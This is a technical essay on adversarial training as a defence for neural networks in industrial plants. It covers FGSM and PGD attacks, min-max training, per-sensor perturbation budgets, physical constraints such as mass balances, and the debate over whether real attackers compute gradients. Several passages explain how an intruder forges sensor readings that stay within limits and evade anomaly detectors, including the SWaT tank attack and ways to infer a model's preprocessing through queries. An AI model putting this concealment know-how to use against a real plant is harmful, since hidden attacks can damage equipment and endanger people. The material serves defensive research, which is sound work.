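# Adversarial training as a defence for industrial neural networks

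## Industrial neural networks and the attacks they face

Adversarial training makes neural networks harder to fool. During training, an algorithm makes the small change to each input that most damages the network's output, and the network is then adjusted until it gives the correct output despite the change. Researchers developed the method for image recognition after they found that changes too faint to see could make an accurate network misclassify an object. Networks that monitor industrial processes have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) tested three fault-diagnosis networks against six kinds of attack and reported that they were highly vulnerable.

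A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *A decade of adversarial examples* (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, 2025) describes a network as layers of neurons that feed one another. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a non-linear function. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the input, which is what an attacker wants.

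### What the networks do in a plant

In fault detection and diagnosis, the network takes recent readings of temperature, pressure and flow and outputs either "normal" or the name of a fault. *Explainability* (2021), a study of chemical processes, reached its best detection accuracy, 96.43%, when the input combined the current sample with the two previous ones. For motors and other machinery, the input is often a vibration signal. *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) reported that attacks on this kind of data had not been studied. A missed fault leaves a damaged machine running. A false alarm can also do harm, because it may lead to a shutdown. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, points out that stopping a chemical plant loses production and takes the plant through shutdown and start-up,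 the phases in which accidents are concentrated.

A visual inspection network takes a camera image of a product and returns "accept" or "reject", sometimes with an outline of the defect. If it makes a mistake, a bad part may be shipped or a good one scrapped. An attacker could alter the image file, or perhaps the object itself, since Trusov and colleagues list printed stickers and shadows among the things that have fooled image classifiers outside the laboratory.

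Detectors of attacks on control systems are the only industrial networks that have an opponent by definition. They monitor sensors and the states of pumps and valves across a plant, and raise an alarm when the pattern looks wrong. They learn mostly from normal operation because, as *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) explains, normal behaviour is repetitive and easier to collect than a varied set of attacks. A missed attack lets the intruder continue, while frequent false alarms lead staff to ignore the detector.

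A soft sensor estimates a quantity that is hard to measure, such as the composition of a product, from quantities that are easier to measure. Its output is a number, so an attack pushes the estimate up or down instead of changing a label. *Enhanced Fault Detection and Cause Identification Using Integrated Attention Mechanism* (2024) mentions a soft sensor that predicts key variables of a simulated chemical plant. An operator or controller that acts on a false estimate corrects an error that does not exist, and the product drifts out of specification.

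Learned controllers turn measurements directly into a valve position or a setpoint, so nobody checks a wrong output before it affects the process. Alhazmi describes the plant's other layers: feedback loops hold the process at its operating point, optimising software coordinates the loops, alarms call the operator, and a separate safety system shuts the plant down as a last resort. How much harm one fooled network can do depends on which of those layers still work and whether they rely on the same falsified sensors.

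### Two data sources that recur

Much of the published evidence comes from one simulation and one small water plant.

The simulation is the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993 and modelled on a real chemical process. Four reactants form two products in a reaction that gives off heat, and the plant is unstable without feedback control, as *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020) notes. Each record holds 52 values, most of them sampled every three minutes. The variable list in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) divides these into 41 measurements and 11 manipulated variables, which are the settings the control system sends out, though papers tend to call all 52 sensors. The distinction matters for security because forged measurements and forged commands travel by different routes. The faults include a change in the temperature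 of the reactor's cooling water, the loss of a feed, a sticking valve and a slow drift in the reaction kinetics. The commonly used data have 21 faults plus normal operation, according to *Twin Transformer using Gated Dynamic Learnable Attention mechanism* (2024); an extended set that Reinartz, Kulahci and Ravn published in 2021 has 28. Unlike labels from a real plant, the simulation's labels are perfect, because the experimenter switches each fault on.

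Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a physical plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that treats five gallons of water a minute in six stages, from the raw-water tank through chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, dechlorination and reverse osmosis to storage. In *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) ran the plant continuously for 11 days and logged 51 sensors and actuators every second, for a total of 946,722 samples. The plant ran normally for seven days, and they attacked it on the other four. The paper lists 36 attacks, but *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the dataset page of the university's security centre, iTrust, lists 41.

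The attackers intercepted data packets and rewrote sensor values before they reached the controllers. In one attack, they raised the reported level of a tank to 1,100 mm for several minutes. The controller therefore kept a pump running while the real level fell below its low mark, which would eventually have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps. Of the 36 attacks, 26 targeted a single point in a single stage.

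These attacks used large forged values aimed at ordinary control logic, and nobody computed them from a neural network's gradient, so they are not adversarial examples. A network trained on SWaT is meant to detect them. An adversarial attack would make a further, smaller change to the readings to hide the first attack from the detector. Both attacks need the same access, which Goh and colleagues assumed the attacker had.

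### Adversarial examples and their vocabulary

An adversarial example is an input deliberately and slightly altered to make a trained network give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label, and for every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see.

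The words "on purpose" matter in that definition because a network can tolerate large random changes to its input and still fail on much smaller computed ones. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The digits became almost unreadable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Computed changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Tests showing that a plant's model tolerates sensor noise therefore tell an engineer very little about whether it would withstand an attacker.

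An evasion attack alters the inputs to a model in use, while a poisoning attack alters the data the model learns from. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, lists the two separately in its taxonomy of attacks, and adversarial training is a defence against evasion. An engineer worried about tampering with a plant's historical records needs other measures first, starting with control over who can write to those records.

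Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and gradients, while in a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Keeping the model secret gives limited protection because adversarial examples transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that images made to fool one network often fooled another, even one trained on different data. An attacker can therefore train a surrogate model, craft adversarial examples against it, and use them on the target. Transfer is uneven, though. In their comparison of six MNIST models, images crafted against one model produced error rates from 2% to 87% on the others.

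Trusov and colleagues object to the word "attack". They argue that a person still classifies the altered image correctly, so a correct function exists and the network has not been trained well enough to match it. They are right that the flaw exists whether or not anyone exploits it, but in a plant, how urgently it needs repair depends largely on who can access the inputs.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make, and two norms are common for measuring it. The L∞ norm of a change δ is the biggest absolute change to any single input, so a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every sensor reading by up to 0.1 at once. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an L2 budget of 0.1, the attacker may change one reading by 0.1, or all 52 Tennessee Eastman variables by about 0.014 each. The same ε therefore allows a far stronger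 attack under L∞, and results under the two norms are not directly comparable. ε also usually applies to scaled inputs, so the same value corresponds to a different number of degrees or bar on each instrument.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A robust accuracy figure is meaningless without both the attack and the budget. It is also optimistic, since a better attack within the same budget might have found more errors.

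### From the gradient to an attack

Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. For a small change $\delta$ the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g^{\top}\delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

The attacker wants $g^{\top}\delta$ as large as possible while no component of $\delta$ exceeds ε. The sum $g^{\top}\delta$ has one term per input, and each term is greatest when that input moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient. The sizes of the gradients drop out and only their signs remain:

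$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this attack as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It requires only one gradient computation. Under an L2 budget, the same reasoning gives a step of length ε along the gradient $g$ itself, $\delta = \varepsilon g / \lVert g \rVert_2$. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this version as a close relative of FGSM.

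In an invented example with two sensors, a linear classifier has weights $w = (2, -1)$ and no constant term, and it assigns the label +1 when $w^{\top}x$ is positive. The readings are $x = (0.5, 0.2)$ and the true label is $y = +1$. The margin, $y\,w^{\top}x$, is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-0.8})$, is 0.371. The loss rises if the first reading falls or the second rises, so with ε = 0.1 FGSM produces $x' = (0.4, 0.3)$. This reduces the margin to 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.474.

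The classifier still gives the right label. The margin fell by 0.3, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues show that for logistic regression, no attack within the L∞ budget can reduce the margin by more than this. To flip the label, the attacker would need a budget above 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

Under this rule, the reduction in margin grows with the number of inputs. With 52 sensors, half with weights of size 2 and half with weights of size 1, the same ε of 0.1 removes 7.8 from the margin. Random errors of ±0.1 on every sensor would mostly cancel, typically shifting the margin by about 1.1. Goodfellow and colleagues argued from this that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear functions of many inputs, not because of extreme non-linearity, as had been guessed earlier.

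Networks are not exactly linear, however, and a full step of ε may overshoot the point where the loss is highest. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The projection Π pulls the point back inside the budget, which for L∞ means clipping each input to within ε of its original value. With α = 0.04, the first sensor of the example goes from 0.50 to 0.46 and then 0.42. The third step would take it to 0.38, but clipping returns it to 0.40. PGD ends at the same point as FGSM because the gradient of a linear model has the same signs everywhere. On a deep network the signs can change along the way, and then the extra steps make the attack stronger.

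### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which FGSM and PGD approximate, and the outer minimum is the training. If the weights bring the inner maximum close to zero for an input, no permitted change to that input can fool the network. But nobody computes the true maximum for a large network. PGD finds a high loss that may not be the highest, so the guarantee depends on how close PGD gets to the true maximum.

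Adversarial training took shape over four years. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, which they continually renewed and mixed into the training data. They wanted to improve ordinary accuracy, and the test error on MNIST fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with a conventional penalty on large weights. Their search for adversarial examples was slow, but FGSM made it much faster. Goodfellow and colleagues then used FGSM to train on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial loss. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this reduced the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they also trained on random noise of the same size, but the error was still 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, so adding noise to the training data is no substitute. When the adversarially trained network gave a wrong label, its average confidence was 81.4%, so an alarm triggered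 by low confidence would have missed many of the failures.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem in the form above and used PGD for the inner part. To test whether PGD was reliable, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST under the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Experiments on images cannot show whether losses cluster as tightly for a window of process readings. *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), still starts from the same expression.

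### Two other things called adversarial training

In the industrial literature, "adversarial training" usually refers to one of two other techniques, neither of which defends against an attacker.

A generative adversarial network consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator produces artificial data, and the discriminator classifies data as real or artificial. The artificial data are useful in fault diagnosis because real examples of faults are scarce. Domain-adversarial adaptation helps when a plant has labelled data from one operating mode and none from another. Engineers train a network to extract features from which a second network cannot identify the mode, so that a diagnosis learned in the labelled mode is more likely to work in the other. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) cites work on both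 methods, and *Fault Diagnosis across Heterogeneous Domains via Self-Adaptive Temporal-Spatial Attention and Sample Generation* (2025) cites "adversarial" methods for applying a diagnosis to conditions absent from the training data.

Specialists also use the term "adversarial training" for methods that don't defend against attacks. Zhao and colleagues' list of its applications includes one method that pulls representations of graphs towards a Gaussian distribution and another that removes hospital-specific bias from health data. The quickest way to tell whether a paper means the defence is to check whether it reports a perturbation budget and accuracy under a named attack. If it reports neither, its "adversarially trained" network may be as easy to fool as any other.

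## Stating what an attacker can change

An adversarially trained network learns to resist the changes that the training attack makes, but it may remain vulnerable to others. Engineers therefore have to define the threat model before training. It specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and so determines the set of permitted changes δ over which the inner maximisation runs. Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, regard the choice of representative attacks as the main difficulty of the method. Image researchers can often reduce that choice to a single ε, but a single number describes very little of a plant, where many kinds of sensor are wired to different places and all measure one connected process.

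### Access, knowledge and aim

A reading typically travels from the sensor to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the small computer that runs nearby pumps and valves. It then goes to the SCADA system, which collects data from the whole plant for the operators, and on to the historian, the database that stores it. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026) puts the attacker between the sensors and the PLCs, where a false reading deceives the controllers as well as the monitoring network. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) puts the attacker between the PLCs and SCADA, so the controllers still receive the true readings. The paper adds that an attacker could also exploit a software flaw in the historian, or in the computer that runs the detector, to the same end.

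Erba and colleagues also distinguish attackers by how much they can reach. Someone who has taken over the SCADA system can read and rewrite everything. Someone who taps the network may read everything but rewrite only the sensor readings from one substation, and an intruder confined to a single substation can neither read nor rewrite anything beyond it. This access determines which attacks work. In a replay attack, the intruder sends recorded readings from a normal day in place of the live ones. Erba and colleagues found that this increased the number of alarms when the attacker controlled less than 95% of the signals, because the replayed values no longer fitted the remaining live ones. An attack designed around the links between sensors needed only 4 of 82 sensors to make the detector miss most of what it had caught before.

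In the training problem, any signal the attacker cannot reach gets a budget, ε, of zero. The budget limits only changes to a signal's value. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack that changes when network observations arrive but leaves their values intact. No choice of ε covers this attack, so a plant whose readings could arrive late or out of order needs a separate defence.

What the attacker knows matters less for training than for judging how likely an attack is. The defender has the network's gradients and may as well train against a white-box attacker. A real intruder, however, has difficulty getting information. Erba and colleagues assume that nobody can send trial inputs to a live detector, since each failure might raise the alarm, so their black-box attacker learns normal behaviour by eavesdropping. Similarly, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramer (2023) argue in *Evading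 Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that a query the system flags as bad is worse for the attacker than one that passes, because it triggers further security checks. Ghosh and colleagues, by contrast, allow the attacker to send queries.

Keeping the preprocessing secret helps little against an attacker who can query the model. A model that cuts N readings into windows of length L, moving S readings at a time, produces (N − L)/S + 1 outputs if it adds no padding. Ghosh and colleagues describe an attacker who counts the outputs for inputs of several lengths and solves for L and S.

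An attacker may make abnormal data look normal to hide an intrusion or a fault, or make normal data look abnormal so that false alarms wear the operators out and they stop responding. Adversarial training alters abnormal samples to defend against the first attack and normal samples to defend against the second. Erba and colleagues argue that it does not apply to detectors that learn only from normal operation, because the defender has no attack samples to alter. This is a good objection for concealment but a weaker one for false alarms, because the defender does have normal samples to alter.

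### Budgets in physical units

Engineers usually standardise sensor data before training by subtracting each sensor's mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ. A budget of ε in standardised data then allows a change of up to εσ in physical units. For a hypothetical pressure sensor with a σ of 10 kPa, an ε of 0.1 lets the attacker shift the reading by up to 1 kPa. If the transmitter is accurate to 0.1% of a 4,000 kPa span, its error can reach 4 kPa even without an attack. The network is then being trained to withstand changes smaller than the sensor's normal error, so high robust accuracy at this ε would be almost meaningless.

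Raising ε for every sensor doesn't solve the problem. A sensor's σ reflects how much the process moved while the plant was collecting data, which has no fixed relation to what an attacker could do. A variable that swings freely gets a large budget, while a tightly controlled one has a small σ and so gets a tiny budget, even if an intruder could easily forge it.

The instrument's rated error is a better starting point. Two correctly working transmitters on the same pipe can differ by twice their rated error, so a false reading that far off may not look suspicious even where a second instrument exists. The invented budgets below let the attacker change each reading by up to twice the sensor's rated error, except for a temperature sensor that the attacker cannot reach.

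| Sensor | σ in training data | Change allowed by ε = 0.1 | Transmitter error | Budget | Budget in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 10 kPa | 1 kPa | 4 kPa | 8 kPa | 0.8 |
| Inflow | 2 m³/h | 0.2 m³/h | 0.5 m³/h | 1 m³/h | 0.5 |
| Tank level | 100 mm | 10 mm | 5 mm | 10 mm | 0.1 |
| Hard-wired temperature | 3 °C | 0.3 °C | 0.5 °C | 0 | 0 |

The shared ε happens to suit the level sensor. It is eight times too small for pressure, and it allows changes to the temperature signal, which the attacker cannot reach.

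Ghosh and colleagues set the budget of sensor j to a fixed fraction of its observed range, $\varepsilon_j = \alpha\,(\max_i X_{i,j} - \min_i X_{i,j})$. This accounts for the sensors' different scales, but the range depends on what the process did while the data were recorded, and a single start-up can widen it. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, takes limits from engineering documents where they exist and from recorded data otherwise. On his simulated chemical process, the highest permitted rates of change ranged from 0.053 to 275.67 per second, a factor of 5,201. The factor is this large partly because the sensors use different units, such as kilopascals and percentages, but a single constant for all sensors would ignore those units too.

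Blakely's four tiers of disturbance severity also help decide how far a budget should extend. In the first tier, the altered values stay where the channel normally sits. The second spreads them well beyond normal operation but inside the channel's limits, the third pushes them towards the limits, and the fourth allows them past. For one simulator channel, his parameters imply a standard deviation of about 5% of the permitted range at the first tier and 17% at the second. An ordinary limit alarm can catch values that leave the range, and first-tier values are designed to be hard to tell from normal variation. A learned detector can add most at the second tier, where the values are abnormal but don't trigger a limit alarm. By the same logic, a training budget that extends past the alarm limits uses the network's capacity on attacks that a cheaper device already catches.

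### Constraints that plant data add

Let $x_{t,j}$ be the reading of sensor j at time t, $\delta_{t,j}$ the attacker's change to it and $x' = x + \delta$ the forged record. The simplest constraints keep each value physically possible and within its own budget:

$$\ell_j \le x'_{t,j} \le u_j, \qquad |\delta_{t,j}| \le \varepsilon_j.$$

Time adds another limit. A thermometer that jumps from 10 to 50 degrees in one step would probably trip a safety mechanism or bring an operator to look. Ghosh and colleagues therefore require

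$$\lVert \delta_{t+1} - \delta_t \rVert_2 < 2\tau,$$

and propose to meet this by keeping ε below τ. That works for one sensor. If 51 sensors all swing from −ε to +ε together, however, the norm on the left is 2ε√51, or about 14ε, and the condition can fail. A separate limit for each sensor, applied to the forged readings themselves, avoids the difficulty and matches what a rate-of-change alarm would check:

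$$|x'_{t+1,j} - x'_{t,j}| \le r_j.$$

Many networks read sliding windows, so the same reading appears in several inputs. With windows of four readings that advance one at a time, each reading appears in up to four windows. An algorithm that attacks each window separately may give that reading four different false values, but a real attacker can send only one. For any two windows w and w′,

$$\delta^{(w)}_t = \delta^{(w')}_t \quad \text{for every } t \in w \cap w'.$$

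The easiest way to keep a changed value the same in every window that contains it is to alter the original series and then cut the windows. An attacker working in real time must also commit to each value before seeing the next, which is why Erba and colleagues computed their forgeries in milliseconds, one time step at a time.

Pumps and many valves report discrete states, so $x'_{t,j}$ must belong to a set such as {0, 1}. Erba and colleagues round these entries to the nearest allowed state and then correct the readings that depend on them, since a speed sensor has to read zero when its pump is off. Ghosh and colleagues forbid changes to the reported actuator states. They reason that the actuators carry out the physical attack, and that forging their states usually requires compromising the controller more deeply.

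The last constraint concerns the links between sensors. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write any collection of such links as $g(x + \delta) \le b$, where g can be any differentiable function, and they give a procedure for learning the constraints from data where nobody has written them down. For a tank with floor area A and level h, a mass balance over an interval Δt gives

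$$\big| A\,(h'_{t+1} - h'_t) - (q'_{\mathrm{in},t} - q'_{\mathrm{out},t})\,\Delta t \big| \le b.$$

Suppose the tank has an area of 2 m² and an attacker hides 0.6 m³/h of unwanted inflow. The real level rises by 5 mm a minute, while the forged level has to stay flat. With b close to zero, the 10 mm budget in the table lasts two minutes. The flow forgery is well within its own limit, but the attacker can't sustain it because of the link between flow and level. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) says that earlier work used such physics to help attackers produce coherent forgeries, and that nobody had measured how far a conservation law reduces the attacker's options.

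Ghosh and colleagues use pairwise correlations between sensors as a rougher substitute for physical laws. They move the readings of positively correlated sensors in the same direction and those of negatively correlated sensors in opposite directions. The resulting changes have the right signs but not the right proportions, so forged readings for a tank could still violate its mass balance.

A relation between sensor readings limits an attacker only if something in the plant checks it. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit of the SWaT water plant in which physical rules extracted from the data flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. Some of the missed attacks targeted stages without the necessary meters, or stayed within normal noise. An engineer who includes a mass balance in the threat model should be able to name the alarm that checks it.

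### Fitting the training attack to the set

PGD needs few changes to handle a separate budget for each sensor. It makes each sensor's step proportional to that sensor's budget $\varepsilon_j$, then clips the perturbed reading to the interval from $\max(\ell_j,\, x_{t,j} - \varepsilon_j)$ to $\min(u_j,\, x_{t,j} + \varepsilon_j)$. It sets δ to zero for signals that the attacker cannot change.

Linear links need a different projection. If the true readings satisfy $Ax = b$, the forged ones do so only when $A\delta = 0$, and the nearest permitted change is

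$$\delta - A^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}A\delta.$$

Two flow meters on an unbranched pipe must agree, so A = (1, −1). If the gradient step changes their readings by 0.3 and −0.1, the projection replaces both changes with 0.1. The result may violate a budget or a rate limit, and the usual remedy is to alternate between the projections until every constraint holds within a small tolerance. This finds a permitted point whenever the constraints are convex and can all be satisfied at once. Constraints on discrete states are not convex, which is one practical reason to freeze those states during training.

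For non-linear links there may be no convenient projection. Nishad and colleagues add penalties to the attack's objective instead. Their attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, whereas training needs the highest loss within a budget, but their penalty carries over. The adapted attack maximises

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \sum_j \Big(\lambda_j \zeta_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho_j \zeta_j^2\Big), \qquad \zeta_j = \max\!\big(g_j(x+\delta) - b_j,\; -\lambda_j/\rho_j\big).$$

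Here $\rho_j$ sets the strictness of constraint j, and the multiplier $\lambda_j$ grows as long as the attack violates that constraint. A penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, so the algorithm should check the finished example. Nishad and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it causes the error and satisfies every constraint. They report success rates 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than those of the strongest earlier method.

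If the algorithm ignores the limits on what an attacker can change while it creates an adversarial example, and corrects the example only at the end, the correction may cancel the attack's effect. The network then trains on weak examples and appears more robust than it is.

A set that is too small produces the same false comfort, as the 1 kPa budget did. If the set is too large, training asks for the impossible. Suppose a fault raises the pressure by 15 kPa and the budget is 8 kPa. The attacker can raise a normal reading by 8 and lower a faulty one by 8, and the two cross. No classifier can label both correctly from the pressure alone. In general, a normal record x and a faulty record z stay distinguishable under separate budgets only if at least one reading satisfies

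$$|x_{t,j} - z_{t,j}| > 2\varepsilon_j.$$

An engineer can check this on the training data before training the network. If a fault fails the check, the engineer can either use a smaller budget, where the threat model allows one, or protect a sensor that reveals the fault.

### Pixel noise and physical objects

For a camera, the form of the attack depends on whether the intruder can reach the image file or only the scene. An intruder with access to the file can change every pixel slightly, and the usual L∞ budget describes this kind of change well. Such changes rarely still work when photographed. In conference slides, Mathis Hammel shows a computed change that made a network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign in the raw file but lost its effect in a smartphone photograph. He lists camera noise, angle, lighting and background as causes, and notes that larger stickers withstand noise better.

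A sticker or printed object changes few pixels, but it can change them completely. If m is a mask that equals 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and p is the printed pattern,

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p,$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The budget is now the area of the patch, along with the places where someone could put it. A change in lighting needs yet another form, such as $x' = ax + c$ with limits on the brightness factors a and c. None of these sets contains the others, and a network that resists faint noise across the image may fail on a sticker.

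Training on a patch should include the variation in conditions it will meet on the production line. *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, a guest article for the automation-security alliance ISAGCA, mentions field tests in which environmental conditions cut the success of patches by up to 64%, though it gives no details of the tests. It sensibly recommends printing known adversarial patterns, putting them on representative parts during factory acceptance tests, and varying the light, camera angle and conveyor speed. Attacks on files also have practical limits. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) judges them by whether they survive compression and escape both automatic detection and human inspection, and finds that existing methods tend to achieve one at the expense of the others.

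### The dispute over realism

All of this assumes an opponent willing to compute such changes, and many security researchers doubt that one exists. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers subvert learned systems with simple tactics and that practitioners have therefore given defences against adversarial examples low priority. In early 2023, they reported that the AI Incident Database contained no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. They also examined about 9,000 pages from a single month that were hard for a commercial phishing detector to classify. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and the few others they looked at closely used decades-old tricks.

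"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" argues that threat models should count the attacker's costs, including human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the team that needed the fewest queries, 320, submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Research papers that measure cost only in queries leave out human effort.

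A survey supports part of the complaint. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, questioned 271 people who work with AI in industry. Outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion in 4.1% of cases, rising to 34.6% if the attacker did not need to see the model. Many published black-box attacks need 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents allowed a number in that range; most systems permitted far fewer or set no limit. The researchers conclude that studies often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice, though they acknowledge that the real exposure may be larger. They asked about access that organisations grant to third parties, whereas a plant's threat model usually begins with somebody who has broken in.

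*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, says most defences against gradient attacks use a lot of resources for the benefit they provide. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that some supposedly real-world attacks were carried out by academics without malice, so it is unclear who would carry out such attacks in earnest. By contrast, *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences, calls adversarial examples a "clear and present danger" that will grow as AI enters systems that people can gain from manipulating, but concedes that the literature does not yet support using certified defences in practice.

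The argument about gradients is only partly relevant. Gradients speed up the search through the set of permitted changes, but an attacker can also search by trial and error, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes. Training that keeps the worst loss in the set low protects against both kinds of search. The argument about cost still holds, so before adopting worst-case training, a defender should ask whether an intruder with the necessary access would have an easier way to do the same harm.

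Whether an attacker at a plant has reason to compute false readings that evade detection depends on the monitoring. The attackers at the SWaT plant threatened its pumps with crude false readings, and without a detector they would have needed nothing more sophisticated. If Erba and colleagues' result holds elsewhere, an intruder who controls only some of the sensors cannot rely on replaying recorded readings to get past a detector, so computing false ones becomes worth the effort.

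None of this work documents a real attacker evading a neural network in a working plant. Erba and colleagues evaded detectors on a physical testbed, but they did so as researchers. The closest precedent they mention is Stuxnet, which slowed nuclear centrifuges and falsified the reported readings to avoid detection, but did not have to fool a neural network. The lack of documented attacks is weak evidence of safety because, as Brink and colleagues note, little is publicly known about which attacks on machine learning take place. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that they cannot yet prove their own case about whether real attackers compute gradients.

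## The standard procedure and its main variants

Once the threat model has fixed the set of permitted changes, the training itself is a short loop. Most later work starts from the version that Mądry and colleagues used, in which PGD attacks every input and the network learns from the attacked inputs alone:

1. Draw a batch of records and their true labels from the training data.
2. Add a random change to each record, anywhere within the budget.
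3. Take K PGD steps of size α from there, projecting back into the permitted set after each.
4. Hold the resulting inputs x′ fixed and compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights.
5. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.
6. Return to step 1 until the schedule ends. Keep the weights that gave the highest accuracy under attack on separate validation data.

The per-sensor budgets, frozen signals and physical links of the threat model enter at steps 2 and 3 and nowhere else.

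Step 4 treats x′ as a constant, although x′ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, for which the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at the input that maximises it. Mądry and colleagues concede that the theorem's conditions don't strictly hold, since networks aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In their training runs, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

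### Choosing the settings

The number of steps K and the step size α should be chosen together. A random start may lie at one edge of the budget while the worst point lies at the opposite edge, 2ε away, so Kα should be at least 2ε. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 with an ε of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. That totals 14, just short of 2ε = 16. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, took ten steps of the same size, and *Ignition Phase* (2025) took 20 steps. Additional steps help less and less because the loss levels off after the first few, and each step requires another pass through the network. A step size of about ε/4 is a common compromise, since much smaller steps may not reach the worst point and much larger ones jump back and forth across it.

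With K = 1, the procedure becomes FGSM training. Mądry and colleagues found that at a large ε the network adapted to the single-step attack but had no resistance to PGD, while at a small ε the two attacks produced nearly the same points. They saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times within a batch, since each record gets a new random start the next time it is used.

The papers compared here mostly keep ε constant. The case for raising it gradually from zero comes from small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples. Some learned nothing and gave every input the same label, although they could learn the unattacked task. A gradual increase lets the network learn the task first, but it adds no capacity, so a network that collapses once ε reaches its full value needs more weights or a smaller ε. In fault diagnosis, where most records may be normal, a network that labels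 every record normal can still have fairly high overall accuracy, but measuring accuracy separately for each fault reveals the collapse.

Adversarial training requires a choice of which mode batch normalisation layers use during the attack. These layers rescale internal signals by their mean and spread, which come from the current batch in training mode and from stored running averages in evaluation mode. If the attack runs in training mode, the change computed for one record depends on the other records in the batch, and each of the K passes shifts the stored averages. Running the attack in evaluation mode avoids both problems and targets the function that the plant will run, so it is the natural choice for step 3. The network then returns to training mode for step 4. If the loss uses clean and attacked inputs together, the result also depends on whether they share a batch, because their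 statistics differ.

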